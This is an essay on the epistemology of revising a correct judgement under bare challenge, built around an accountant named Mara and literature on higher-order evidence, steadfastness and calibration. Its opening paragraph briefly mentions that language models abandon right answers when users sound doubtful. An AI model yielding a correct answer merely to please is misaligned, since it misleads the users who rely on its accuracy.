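# Does the motive for doubting a correct judgement affect whether it is rational to revise it?

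## The question and the distinctions it needs

People often give up a judgement when someone else doubts it, even if that person gives no reason to think it wrong. Social psychologists have measured how often this happens since the 1950s. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, ask when it is rational. Both groups have lately begun to study language models, which will also drop a right answer when a user sounds doubtful. Less attention has gone to the narrower question of whether it matters why the other person began to doubt.

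Suppose Mara, who works in an accounts office, adds up a column of invoices and gets 4,310, which is the right total. She gets sums of this kind right 90% of the time. Her manager looks at the sheet, frowns and asks, "Are you sure?" He doesn't point to any figure or propose another total. Mara wants his approval, and she begins to doubt a number she was happy with a minute ago. After some hesitation, she gives it up.

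Asking whether that was rational raises four separate questions. The first is whether Mara should recheck the sum at all. The second is how she should recheck it if she does. She could go down the column with an open mind, or she could hunt for a mistake until she finds something that will pass for one, which would be motivated reasoning (reasoning whose course depends on the conclusion the reasoner wants to reach). The third is whether she should then settle on 4,310, another figure, or no figure for now. The fourth is whether she holds her conclusion for good reasons or only because it stopped him frowning.

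These questions can have different answers. In *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, Falbo discusses a case close to Mara's, taken from the philosopher David Christensen. Two friends split a restaurant bill with a 20% tip. One correctly works out that each owes $32. Frankie, who is equally good at mental arithmetic and is looking at the same bill, gets $37. The friend who got it right might lose confidence, stick to $32, or do the sum again. The first two are ways of treating a belief, but redoing the sum is an action, and Falbo thinks mostly practical considerations determine whether to do it. Others deny that the two are so separate, because someone who ought to double-check can hardly treat the matter as settled. Still, "you should have checked" and "you should not have believed it" are different criticisms, and Mara could deserve either one without the other.

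### Evidence about the sum and evidence about the adder

The invoices are Mara's first-order evidence, which bears directly on what the total is. Higher-order evidence concerns how well she has judged the first-order evidence. If she learns that she did the sum after 36 hours awake, the invoices stay the same, but she has learned something that seems to matter. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* opens with a similar case, in which a detective reaches a rational belief about a murderer and then remembers that he has not slept for days.

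The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents the standard example, a pilot called Aisha. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and she is right about what they show. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs a person's reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The gauge readings still support her answer, but it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. Philosophers have been arguing for two decades about how to reconcile these two facts.

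A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Mara might find an extra invoice in a drawer, which would be evidence that 4,310 is wrong. She might find out that the office scanner confuses ones with sevens, in which case the printed figures are no longer good evidence of what the suppliers charged. Or she might learn about her lost sleep. Richard Feldman argued that defeat by higher-order evidence, such as the lost sleep, differs from defeat by a faulty source. If the scanner is faulty, Mara can still say that she responded properly to the figures in front of her, but if she has lost sleep, she has to doubt that she did. Her lost sleep also gives a rested colleague who adds up the same column no reason to doubt their own total, and it would have counted against any total Mara reached, whereas the extra invoice counts against 4,310 in particular.

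Evidence that someone is unreliable also doesn't have to be evidence that they reason badly. Ye imagines a doctor who has taken a drug that makes her miss symptoms, but who may reason faultlessly from the ones she notices. Mara would be unreliable in the same way if she had a habit of leaving invoices in the envelope.

Unlike an invoice, her manager's frown might be higher-order evidence, if he frowns at wrong totals more often than at right ones. If he frowns at everything, it tells her nothing. A challenge can be such a poor sign of error that one may ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a person who tells you that you have swallowed a hallucinogenic drug. This calls for some rethinking if the person is a trusted friend, but it seems not to if he is a known practical joker with a smirk on his face.

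Mara can also have a doubt with no evidence behind it. Tiozzo (2025), in *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters*, thinks that such a doubt can still defeat a belief, in one of two senses of "rational". A belief is substantively rational if it is the correct response to one's reasons, and structurally rational if it coheres with one's other attitudes. If the frown carries no information, Mara has acquired no reason against 4,310, and her belief is as substantively rational as before. But while she thinks "I probably botched that sum", she cannot coherently go on believing 4,310 on the basis of that sum.

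Peter Graham and Jack Lyons object that Mara could restore coherence just as well by dropping the doubt, so it is arbitrary to insist that she give up the total. Tiozzo replies that the doubt is a real defeater for as long as she has it, even if she later gives it up. That may well be right, but coherence requires only that she revise something, not that she revise the total. It takes a further argument to show that her doubt made it rational to abandon the total.

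### Motive and basis

Mara's motive is what she wants from reconsidering, which might be approval, relief from an awkward moment, or an accurate total. In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew a related distinction between two kinds of social influence. Normative influence works through the wish to meet other people's expectations, for instance to win their favour or escape ridicule. Informational influence works through treating what other people think as evidence about the facts.

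The basis of a belief is what it actually rests on in the believer's mind, as opposed to what could be said for it. Most philosophers explain this in terms of causes, but a cause of a belief need not be its basis. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not part of his evidence for that belief.

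A wish for approval can work in the same way. Suppose that on another day Mara's total is wrong, and she rechecks it only to please her manager. She finds that she skipped an invoice and corrects the figure. The wish prompted her to recheck, but she bases the new total on the invoice. In the original story she finds no mistake and drops the total anyway, so it is much harder to say what she bases her change of mind on, apart from the frown and the wish.

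A belief is supported if a person's evidence favours it, whether or not she holds it for that reason. It is well-founded if she also holds it on the basis of that evidence. (Philosophers usually say "propositionally justified" and "doxastically justified".) Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, explains the difference with two jurors who have heard the same strong case for guilt at trial. Miss Knowit believes the defendant guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Mara would be in Miss Not's position if she had all the invoices on her desk but never added them up, and believed the total was 4,310 because her manager had forecast that figure.

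Moretti and Piazza (2019), in *The many ways of the basing relation*, define a well-founded belief as one that rests on a reason which justifies it. Turri argues that this definition is too weak. His next juror knows the damning facts and infers guilt from them, but only because she read in tea leaves that those facts make guilt likely. She has the right evidence but uses it badly. Mara would do the same if she forgot to carry a one into the tens column and then made that column's total one too high, so that the errors cancelled.

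The same distinction applies to giving up a belief. Suppose Mara really has been awake for 36 hours, and that her evidence therefore favours lower confidence. She knows about the lost sleep but gives it no thought, and lowers her confidence because of the frown. Her evidence favours the doubt, but she doesn't doubt for a good reason. Much of the disagreement about motives depends on whether one takes "was it rational?" to be about what the evidence favours or about the reason for the doubt.

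### Being right and being rational

Whether the total is correct is a separate question from whether Mara is rational, which depends on how she handles the information she has. If she makes two errors that cancel out, she reaches the right total irrationally. She could also add faultlessly and get a wrong total because a supplier misprinted an invoice, and nobody would call her irrational. Epistemologists take it for granted that a justified belief can be false. Edmund Gettier's 1963 argument about knowledge includes an example in which someone believes, on good evidence, that Jones owns a Ford when he doesn't.

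A person can also rationally *abandon* a truth, though this is less obvious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson. You see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother claims that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. There is no twin, and the mother is a compulsive liar. If you heard her claim and knew nothing about her, you would no longer be justified in believing that Tom took the book, although he did. Mara would be in a similar position if a trusted colleague told her, in good faith but mistakenly, that one of the invoices was a duplicate.

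Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield have argued that higher-order evidence is predictably misleading. A thinker who has already responded perfectly to her first-order evidence can expect that giving any weight to doubts about her reasoning will move her away from what that evidence supports, and so, as a rule, from the truth. But she cannot tell from the inside that she has responded perfectly. Mara gets one in ten of her sums wrong, and the wrong ones presumably feel much like the others when she finishes them.

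So the fact that Mara was right does not settle whether she should have held firm. An observer may know that the total is 4,310, but Mara does not have that knowledge to rely on. Some philosophers think that having *reasoned* correctly from the invoices entitles her to stand by her result. This is a claim about how well she reasoned, and it needs a separate argument.

### What a challenge carries

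"Are you sure?" is a bare challenge, meaning that it expresses disagreement or doubt without giving an argument, a new fact or an alternative answer. The manager can ask it without implying that he has read the figures. If he had said "I make it 4,370", he would have asserted an alternative answer, and Mara would have learned that another attempt at the sum came out differently, which is what Frankie's friend learns at the restaurant. If he had said "you left out the printer's invoice for March", he would have given her an argument she could check against the pile.

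Unsupported yielding is abandoning a correct answer under pressure that comes with no supporting evidence. Warranted updating is changing an answer because the information received gives good reason to, judged by what was available at the time. Mara's update can therefore be fully warranted and still leave her with the wrong answer, as it would with the mistaken colleague.

*Assertions Only?* (Bronner 2013) describes a dispute over whether a speaker must respond to a challenge that comes without reasons for doubt. Dialectical foundationalists hold that some assertions need no defence against such challenges. Egalitarians such as Michael Rescorla hold that a speaker must defend or withdraw any assertion that someone challenges. Bronner argues that a defence need not be a further assertion. A man who says that his watch is broken can simply hold it up, and Mara could turn the sheet round and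 run her pen down the column. Rescorla also distinguishes *having* a justified belief from justifying it to somebody. Mara might therefore fail to satisfy her manager, and have to withdraw her claim under the egalitarian rule, while remaining just as justified in believing it.

What Mara says can differ from what she believes. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, call it compliance when people conform in public but not in private, and acceptance when they conform in both. They point out that most measures of conformity mix the two. Their task measures the two separately in the same person, and they found that compliance grew with the size of the majority. If Mara murmurs "maybe not" but remains privately certain of 4,310, she has complied. She hasn't changed her belief, so any complaint against her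 is about her candour or her nerve.

Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence would weaken when people think that nobody can trace a judgement back to them. This suggests testing whether Mara would still doubt her total on an anonymous form. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* pairs the desire to be liked with compliance and the desire to be right with private acceptance. Mara does not fit this pairing, because she wants to be liked but actually stops believing her total.

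There are five main ways to judge Mara. On the steadfast view, she should keep her total if it is correct and well reasoned, and her manager's doubt does not count against it. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defends a version of this view for people who have thoroughly examined their evidence. Defenders of an independence principle answer that Mara must set aside the disputed calculation when she estimates how likely she is to have erred, and should then doubt her total only as far as that likelihood warrants. Philosophers who assess a change of mind by its basis can call hers irrational if she made it to please, even if the evidence happens to favour it. Others would treat the motive as evidence, because once Mara notices that a wish for approval made her doubt, she has learned something about how far to trust the doubt. One can also hold that motives may properly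 influence whether she rechecks her calculation, but not what total she writes down.

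## The view that a correct, well-reasoned judgement should stand

The steadfast view builds on the fact that if the figures on Mara's sheet add up to 4,310, her manager's frown doesn't change that. Because the figures entail the total, its probability given them is 1, and adding any information consistent with the figures leaves it at 1, including information about Mara's sleep or her manager's reaction. She also reached the total by adding correctly, so her belief is both supported and well-founded, and it is hard to see what could be irrational about keeping it.

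Philosophers often call this the "right reasons" view. It lets people hold firm only if they have reasoned correctly. If two equally good adders disagree about a column, the one who added correctly should keep their answer and the other should give way, even if nothing but the column itself shows who is right. If Mara got the sum wrong, she should change her answer, and she should have done so before anyone frowned.

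On this view, the motive doesn't affect whether the revision is rational. If the invoices require Mara to believe 4,310, abandoning that belief is the same mistake whether she does it to please her manager, out of modesty, or after carefully estimating her error rate. Her motive may explain why she made the mistake, but it isn't what makes the revision a mistake. Tal explicitly concludes in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?* that the reasons that determine whether a belief is rational are independent of a person's motives for reassessing it.

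### Titelbaum's fixed-point argument

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues against the obvious reply that doubts about one's reasoning are just more evidence and should count like the rest. He starts from akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. The equivalent for beliefs is to believe something while also believing that it is irrational to believe it, as Mara would if she thought "The total is 4,310, but it's irrational for me to believe that." Titelbaum's Akratic Principle is that holding both beliefs is always rationally flawed. The principle doesn't specify which of the two she should drop.

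Suppose that Mara's situation requires her to believe 4,310, but also permits her to believe that believing 4,310 is irrational. Then she could have a flawless set of attitudes that includes the second belief. If that set leaves out the belief in 4,310, it lacks a belief that her situation requires, so it is not flawless. If it includes the belief in 4,310, she is akratic, so again it is not flawless. The supposition therefore contradicts itself. When a situation requires a belief, it can never be rational to think that the belief is irrational.

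This shows that the mistaken thought would lead Mara into irrationality, but not why good evidence couldn't support it. Titelbaum's second argument addresses that. Suppose there is a rule that one should believe what a reliable source says, and a reliable source tells Mara, "It is irrational to believe anything on somebody's say-so." The rule allows her to believe this. But she would then believe something on somebody's say-so while thinking it irrational to do so, which is akratic, so the rule must have an exception.

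A narrow exception for testimony that contradicts the testimony rule itself is not enough. The source could say instead, "Either it is irrational to believe testimony, or you have no hands." That sentence does not contradict the rule, so Mara is still permitted to believe it. Since she can see her hands, she can then infer that it is irrational to believe testimony, which is the belief the exception was meant to block. Titelbaum concludes that every rule of rationality must have a much wider exception, so that none ever permits a false belief about what rationality requires. He summarizes this as "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." He thinks it would be ad hoc to limit the exception to beliefs about one's own present situation, because whatever lets Mara work out what her own evidence requires would also let her work out what anyone else's requires.

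To apply this to disagreement, he imagines Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic and are working on the same problem. Greg gets it right. Suppose Greg ought to suspend judgement when he hears Ben's different answer. Then if a thousand expert mathematicians told him that his figures entail the opposite answer, he presumably ought to adopt their answer and accept that his figures never supported his own. But the figures did support it, so he would have a false belief about what his evidence required, which is irrational. Greg therefore shouldn't defer to the mathematicians, and since Ben differs from them only in degree, he shouldn't defer to Ben either.

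Even if every step is sound, the argument doesn't fully cover Mara's case, because the slogan applies only to mistakes that one could detect by thought alone. A bare "Are you sure?" could lead her to think "These figures don't support 4,310", which would be a mistake of that kind. But it could also lead her to think "I skipped an invoice". That would be a mistake about what happened at her desk, and Titelbaum accepts that a person can make such a mistake without being irrational.

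Mara also forms no false belief about what the invoices support. She just stops believing 4,310. To show that this is irrational, Titelbaum must extend his argument from the thousand experts to Ben, and then to a mere frown. Someone could reject these extensions by holding that doubt can justify suspending judgement but nothing more. Titelbaum himself is willing to grant that the experts might reduce Greg's justification, provided that they never reverse it.

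One can also reject the conclusion of Titelbaum's argument and infer that its starting point, the ban on akrasia, is false. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against the fixed-point thesis from the platitude that a rational belief can be false, whatever it is about. If that holds for beliefs about rationality too, and the requirements of rationality apply to everyone, the platitude conflicts with the ban. A reader who is surer of the platitude will reject the ban. Titelbaum warns that a critic who does this can no longer make the usual complaint against someone who defers to the experts about what the figures support but keeps her own answer, which is that she is akratic.

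### Tal's dilemma

Tal reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He assumes that a belief is rational if and only if it fits the person's total evidence and she bases it on that evidence properly. Suppose Mara gets some sign that her belief is irrational. If she made no error, the sign is misleading about what the invoices support. If she did make an error, she should already have corrected it based on the invoices, so the sign doesn't change what she should believe. She can't tell which case she is in, but she knows that the sign could change what she should believe only if it is misleading. Tal infers that she should form her belief without it.

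"Are you sure?" fits Tal's dilemma well, because it suggests a mistake without suggesting the right answer. If Mara had added wrongly, only the invoices could lead her to the correct total. Tal also denies that suspending judgement is a safe default, though it may look cautious. He treats it as an attitude, like belief or disbelief, and holds that it is rational only when the evidence is suitably balanced, which Mara's is not.

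Misleading evidence often changes what one should believe, as Tal agrees. The testimony of Tom Grabit's mother does so for someone who knows nothing about her. But her story, if true, would be evidence about who took the book, whereas a true report that Mara had added badly would not change what the invoices support.

He compares Mara's position to that of a traveller with a moral duty to reach Rome. She has directions that she knows to be accurate and easy to follow. Someone offers her a second set, which is either accurate and quicker or leads to some random place, and she may use only one set. She ought to keep the first, even if the second is probably fine. The comparison is weakest in assuming that the directions are easy to follow, since Mara reads hers correctly only nine times out of ten. If the traveller only half understood the language of her directions, it would be much less clear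 that she should ignore a passer-by who shook his head. Tal concedes the difference but says it affects what is prudent, not what is rational. The comparison therefore depends on that distinction and can't settle the matter alone.

### Keeping the total but thinking it unjustified

Suppose Mara should keep her total despite strong evidence that she reasoned badly, such as her 36 hours awake. Philosophers disagree about whether she should also think her belief in the total is rational. Titelbaum and Tal say she should. "Level-splitters" say she should base her total on the invoices and judge her reasoning by the evidence about her tiredness. She would then believe that the total is 4,310 and also that she is probably not justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson and Timothy Williamson among the defenders of this position.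 It is attractive because Mara doesn't have to ignore any of her evidence.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, reaches this view by asking what it would take for such doubts to defeat a belief. One of her cases is much like the restaurant bill. If a friend's different answer defeats a correct one, then justification requires both following the correct rules of reasoning and lacking strong evidence that one failed to follow them. These requirements can conflict. Mara ought to believe 4,310 because her invoices entail it, but she also ought to suspend judgement because she has evidence that she is tired.

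Lasonen-Aarnio considers three ways to deal with the conflict. The first is to accept that people sometimes face dilemmas in which they break a correct rule whatever they do. The second is to rank the rule about doubts above the rule about sums. But Mara could also get evidence that she had misapplied the ranking, and she would then need another rule to handle that, and so on. The third is a single master rule that gives the right response to every possible situation, but nobody could grasp such a rule. And if doubts can't defeat the master rule, it is unclear why they should defeat the ordinary rules for adding up. She concludes that a belief can be justified even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't.

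Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that some theories of defeat avoid her main argument, and Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, also defends defeat against it. The regress does seem to prove less than she wants. It shows that doubt must stop somewhere, but that is a poor reason to think it stops at the first step, with Mara's addition.

Many philosophers find the split state incoherent. Sophie Horowitz illustrates this with a story about a detective, and Tal retells a version of it. The detective correctly concludes from her evidence that a suspect is guilty. She then receives strong but misleading information that the evidence points to his innocence. If she splits levels, she believes both that he is guilty and that her evidence supports his innocence. She therefore infers that her evidence is misleading, yet she orders his arrest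 based on that same evidence.

Horowitz also argues that a level-splitter could reason her way out of any doubt. Suppose Mara adds up twenty sheets while exhausted. Each time, she trusts her total and so counts her answer as correct. By the end she has a perfect record and concludes that lack of sleep doesn't affect her. That conclusion is absurd, but if she may trust each total despite her tiredness, it is hard to say where she went wrong.

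Weatherson uses a practical case to try to show that akrasia can be acceptable. Frances rightly thinks that one may lie to prevent a murder, until brilliant Kantian professors give her excellent reasons to think otherwise. An axeman then comes to the door looking for her flatmate. Weatherson concludes that she should lie, and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum answers that the professors' expertise can't be relevant only to what she believes about lying. If it is a reason to believe them, it is equally a reason to follow their advice. And if she has good enough reason to lie anyway, he argues, she has good enough reason to disbelieve them.

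Milder mismatches are easier to defend. Dorst argues in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018) that people are often rationally unsure how confident their evidence entitles them to be, and that some akrasia is then rational. In his toy example, he should be 0.7 confident in a philosophical thesis, 75% confident that 0.7 is the right level, and 25% confident that the right level is 0.6. The weighted average of those levels is 0.675, so he should be slightly more confident than he expects he should be. That mismatch seems harmless, but accepting it doesn't commit anyone to accepting the much greater one in "It's 4,310, and I have no business believing it".

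### Whether a person can use the advice

The main objection to the steadfast view is that people who reason badly can't tell that it doesn't protect their judgements. If Mara tries to follow the advice "stand by your answer if you reasoned well", she will also stand by her wrong totals, since they feel the same to her as her correct ones. The view also seems to permit the pilot Aisha to take off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers.

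Titelbaum replies that the advice is conditional. He compares it to the rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to take the steps needed to do it. People who are wrong about what they ought to do will sometimes take steps they shouldn't, but this doesn't make the rule false. On Mara's bad days, the irrationality began with the addition, and her firmness afterwards was a consequence. He adds that if the invoices required her to believe the total was 4,310, the connection between the invoices and that total must have been obvious enough for her to see, and it doesn't become less obvious when somebody disagrees.

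Tal goes further and denies that good and bad reasoners are in the same position. He thinks that if they really differ in how rational they are, something available to the good reasoner must distinguish the two. But he infers this from his wider theory that a person with a rational belief always has enough justification to think it rational. He doesn't say what Mara could consult. She could add up the column again, but she would have the same one-in-ten chance of error. The difference is available to her in the sense that she would find it by reasoning correctly, but that is little help if she doubts that she is reasoning correctly.

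A better defence separates the rationality of a belief from the wisdom of a policy. Tal thinks people feel Mara must revise because they confuse the two. If she wants beliefs that fit her invoices, it may well be prudent to follow reliable signs of error. Sleeping well would also help, but a belief isn't irrational just because the person who holds it went to bed late. Lasonen-Aarnio similarly distinguishes what is rational from what is reasonable, where being reasonable means following policies that generally lead to knowledge. Following such a policy can lead someone to give up a justified belief, just as an excusable slip in a calculation can lead her to an unjustified result.

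One might object that sleeping is an action, while lowering one's confidence is a change of belief and so open to rational criticism. Tal replies with the example of Watson, who is terrible at assessing evidence but has decent instincts. Psychologists tell him that he is a little more likely to reach the belief his evidence supports by following a hunch than by thinking. Tal says it would still be irrational for Watson to believe things on a hunch, even though that is his best chance of believing what he should. This is less clear if Watson knows that his hunches are right 99 times in 100, because a hunch would then be rather like a reading from a good instrument, and he would have evidence for trusting it.

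Given this distinction, Mara's motive can affect how harshly one judges her, even though the revision is equally irrational either way. If she drops a correct total because she knows that exhausted people make mistakes, a steadfast philosopher can still find the revision sensible and excusable. If she drops it to win approval, she doesn't have that excuse, because wanting to be liked is not a policy for getting sums right.

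"Irrational" now means less than one might have thought, because it no longer settles whether Mara should recheck the column, what she should tell her manager, or whether anyone should blame her. Titelbaum accepts much of this. He is assessing whether a set of attitudes has a rational flaw, which doesn't yet tell anyone what to do, and he even allows that Greg might face a dilemma in which every option is flawed. So people who say that Mara should doubt her total may be recommending a policy that he could also recommend. But they usually also think that once the sleepy detective remembers his lost nights, full confidence is no longer the rational response to everything he knows, and that he may not use the reasoning in question to show that it is.

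## The view that doubt counts only as far as error is independently likely

Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, gives a version of the sleepy detective story in which the case for doubt is about as strong as it can be. A detective investigating a jewel theft has two suspects, and before she looks at any evidence she thinks them equally likely to be guilty. After studying the evidence all night, she concludes that the thief is Lucy. She is right, and she has read the evidence correctly. But her partner, Alex, points out that she has been up all night. On such nights she is always very confident that she has found the culprit, but she does no better than chance. She has good reason to believe Alex.

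Many philosophers, including David Christensen, Adam Elga and Katia Vavova, think the detective's confidence in Lucy's guilt should now drop back to about 50%, where it began. They agree with steadfast philosophers that she reasoned well, but they don't think this entitles her to stay confident. Her evidence still points to Lucy, just as Aisha's gauges still showed enough fuel. But as Ye notes, it seems incoherent to hold a belief while thinking one reached it by something like tossing a coin.

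The tired detective might try to argue that she needn't doubt her conclusion. Even when she's tired she is sometimes right, so what matters is whether she is right this time, and she is if Lucy did it. She rechecks the fingerprints, the letter and the distance from the other suspect's house to the crime scene, and they point firmly to Lucy. She concludes that she must have reasoned well despite the lack of sleep, and that she was lucky. Schoenfield calls this the "lucky me" response. But if the detective had settled on the wrong suspect, she could have argued the same way and found it just as convincing.

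An independence principle rules out the speech because it requires one to set aside the reasoning in question when judging how likely one is to have erred. The detective may use her track record, the time of night and Alex's honesty, but not tonight's conclusions about the fingerprints. Without those conclusions, she has two equally likely suspects and a method no more reliable than a coin toss.

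The 50% comes from where she started, not from the coin. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* shows this by treating a person's judgement as an instrument. Suppose that the instrument can give only two readings, "Lucy" and "not Lucy", and that it is right with probability *r* whichever is true. If the detective's earlier confidence in Lucy's guilt was *p*, then after a reading of "Lucy" it should be

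*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is one half, this simplifies to *p*. If she began the night 80% confident that it was Lucy, she should go back to 80%, as *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* implies. Given Alex's news, she should disregard the night's work but still rely on the rest of what she knew.

### Why set aside good reasoning?

Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, uses a puzzle about a party to explain why it may be reasonable to tell someone to ignore evidence that bears directly on her question, odd as that sounds. Alison learns from an impeccable source that Karla went if and only if Kayla didn't, and that either Kayla went or the twins Layla and Lola both did. She infers that if Layla stayed away, so did Karla. This follows, because without Layla the twins didn't both go, so Kayla went and Karla didn't. Her friend Ben accepts both facts and has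 at least as good a record with such puzzles, but he doesn't think her conclusion follows.

Alison could prove her conclusion again, note that Ben denies it, and infer that Ben has made a mistake. Her proof is valid and nobody disputes the premises, so no evidence of Ben's talent for logic, however strong, would affect it. Christensen thinks she can't dismiss Ben this way, because his disagreement calls into question whether she has reasoned correctly.

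He contrasts this with a version in which Ben hasn't heard the two facts and doubts the conclusion only because claims like it have held for just one in five of their friends' parties. Alison can rightly use the same proof to dismiss this doubt, since she knows something that Ben doesn't. So the independence principle requires her to set aside an argument only when disagreement with its conclusion is a sign that she has reasoned badly.

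The same applies to Mara. If her manager frowns because March totals usually come in under 4,000, she can answer him with the invoices. If he frowns because something looked off when he scanned the column, he is doubting her addition, and she can't use that addition to show that it was right. She can't tell from "Are you sure?" which he means. Christensen also admits that nobody has yet worked out exactly how much a person must set aside. Mara must set aside her addition, but it is less clear whether she should also stop trusting her reading of the figures.

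### What the frown does to Mara's odds

If Mara sets her addition aside, she still knows that she gets 90% of such sums right. Suppose she also knows that her manager challenges 80% of wrong totals and 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 sums, she gets 900 right and 100 wrong, so he challenges 180 right totals and 80 wrong ones. When he challenges a total, her chance of being right therefore falls from 90% to 180 in 260, or about 69%.

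More generally, if he challenges a proportion *a* of right totals and a proportion *b* of wrong ones, then the chance that a challenged total is right is

0.9*a* / (0.9*a* + 0.1*b*).

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Only the ratio of *b* to *a* matters about the manager. If he challenges right and wrong totals equally often, the probability that Mara's total is right stays at 90%, however often he challenges them. It falls to 50% only if he is nine times as likely to challenge a wrong total as a right one, because Mara starts with nine right totals for every wrong one.

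His silence is also evidence. In the original example he lets 740 totals pass and 720 of them are right, so she should be about 97% confident when he says nothing. If she lost confidence at every frown but gained none from his silences, she would end up underestimating her accuracy. How confident she should be after a frown also depends on how often she is right to begin with. If she gets only half her sums right after 36 hours awake, the same frown should lower her confidence from 50% to 20%.

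Nothing in the formula refers to what Mara wants. If the frown is informative, she should be 69% confident, whether or not she wants her manager's approval. If he frowns at everything, she should stay at 90%, and dropping the total would be a mistake even if she did it out of concern for accuracy. Her wish to please him might lead her to overestimate his ability to spot errors, but her mistake would then be a bad estimate of *a* and *b*, which she could also make without caring what he thought of her.

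A fall to 69% doesn't favour switching to another total either. Her manager hasn't suggested one, and the remaining 31% is spread over all the other possible totals, so none is likely to come close to 4,310. But the fall is a good reason to add up the column again. Suppose that her second attempt is also right 90% of the time, whatever happened on the first, and that two wrong attempts rarely give the same total. Then in 162 of the 260 challenged cases she will get the right total both times. In 72 she will correct an error, in 18 she will replace a right total with a wrong one, and in 8 she will be wrong both times.

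If the two totals match, she can be almost certain that they are right. If they differ, the new one is right in 72 cases out of 98, or about 73%, so she has good reason to switch to it. This assumes that she doesn't repeat her mistakes. If she tends to leave invoices in the envelope, adding up the same incomplete pile again will wrongly reassure her.

This seemingly ordinary updating depends on the independence principle, which is why Mara starts from 90%. She treats the number she wrote down as she would a thermometer reading, as something that is usually right. On the steadfast view she would start from 100%, and no frown could lower her confidence.

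### Correcting for a known record

Christensen calls the general idea the Simple Thermometer Model. It says that a person's final confidence should be what it would be if they set aside the disputed reasoning but took into account what they had concluded and how confidently. In his example, Carmen solves the party puzzle and then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 20% of the time. Her confidence should fall to about 80%. Other people's opinions can serve as evidence in the same way. If Frankie is as reliable at splitting bills as the friend who got $32, the friend should give the $32 and Frankie's $37 roughly equal weight. Elga has proposed something close to this for disagreements between equals.

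A correction can raise a person's confidence as well as lower it. Christensen imagines a forecaster who is planning a picnic and thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. If she learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts, she should raise her estimate above 60%.

Sherrilyn Roush has worked out a more exact version of this idea, which she explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It uses a person's calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that she is right at each level of confidence. Psychologists have found that people who are highly confident tend to be overconfident. Suppose that when Mara feels 99% sure of a total, the objective probability that it is right is 90%. Roush's proposal is that she should correct the first number to the second. In symbols,

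P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*,

where P is Mara's own confidence, PR is objective probability and *q* is the claim in question. Given that she is confident to degree *x*, and that claims she holds with that confidence have probability *y* of being true, her confidence should be *y*. If she is underconfident, she should raise it. Her reading of the invoices still matters, because it determines which point on the curve applies. She can also have a separate curve for sums that her manager has challenged, on which 99% might correspond to 69%.

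Roush derives this rule from the requirement that degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, together with the Principal Principle, the principle that confidence should match the known objective chances. The Principal Principle has exceptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. For example, a coin's 50% chance of landing heads is no guide once you have seen how it landed. A steadfast philosopher could claim that the invoices are like a look at the coin, because they determine the total, and so Mara's success rate no longer matters. Mara can use Roush's rule to work out precisely how to correct her confidence if she may not rely on the addition, but it is less clear that the rule can show that she may not rely on it.

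This view may also give too little weight to good reasoning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and Anton's is correct. Both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If their confidence should match that rate, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, and Anton gets no credit for having reasoned better.

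Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz have proposed instead that both should be 60% confident in whatever the evidence really supports. This credits Anton for reasoning correctly, but Roush objects that Ana has no way to follow the advice. Suppose that one of Mara's colleagues added the same column incorrectly and got the same frown. On the Sliwa and Horowitz rule, she should be 69% confident in 4,310, a number she never considered. If the rule is meant to advise people who can't tell whether they have made a mistake, it seems better to accept that she and Mara may be equally confident in different totals. That is a real drawback for anyone who thinks that adding correctly should count for something.

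### Which doubts to ignore

Independence principles can easily lead to scepticism. People can doubt almost anything, and if they had to set aside whatever they doubted, they would soon have nothing left to reason with. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, looks for a principle that requires the detective to lose confidence without requiring everyone to become a sceptic.

She describes a volunteer in an experiment who watches a short video and then reads data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly people. The data convince her, and she comes home with a puppy for her grandmother. Then the experimenters email her to say that half the videos contained subliminal cues that primed viewers to read the data in a particular way, and that everyone who saw those cues found the data compelling. The experimenters can't tell her which video she saw.

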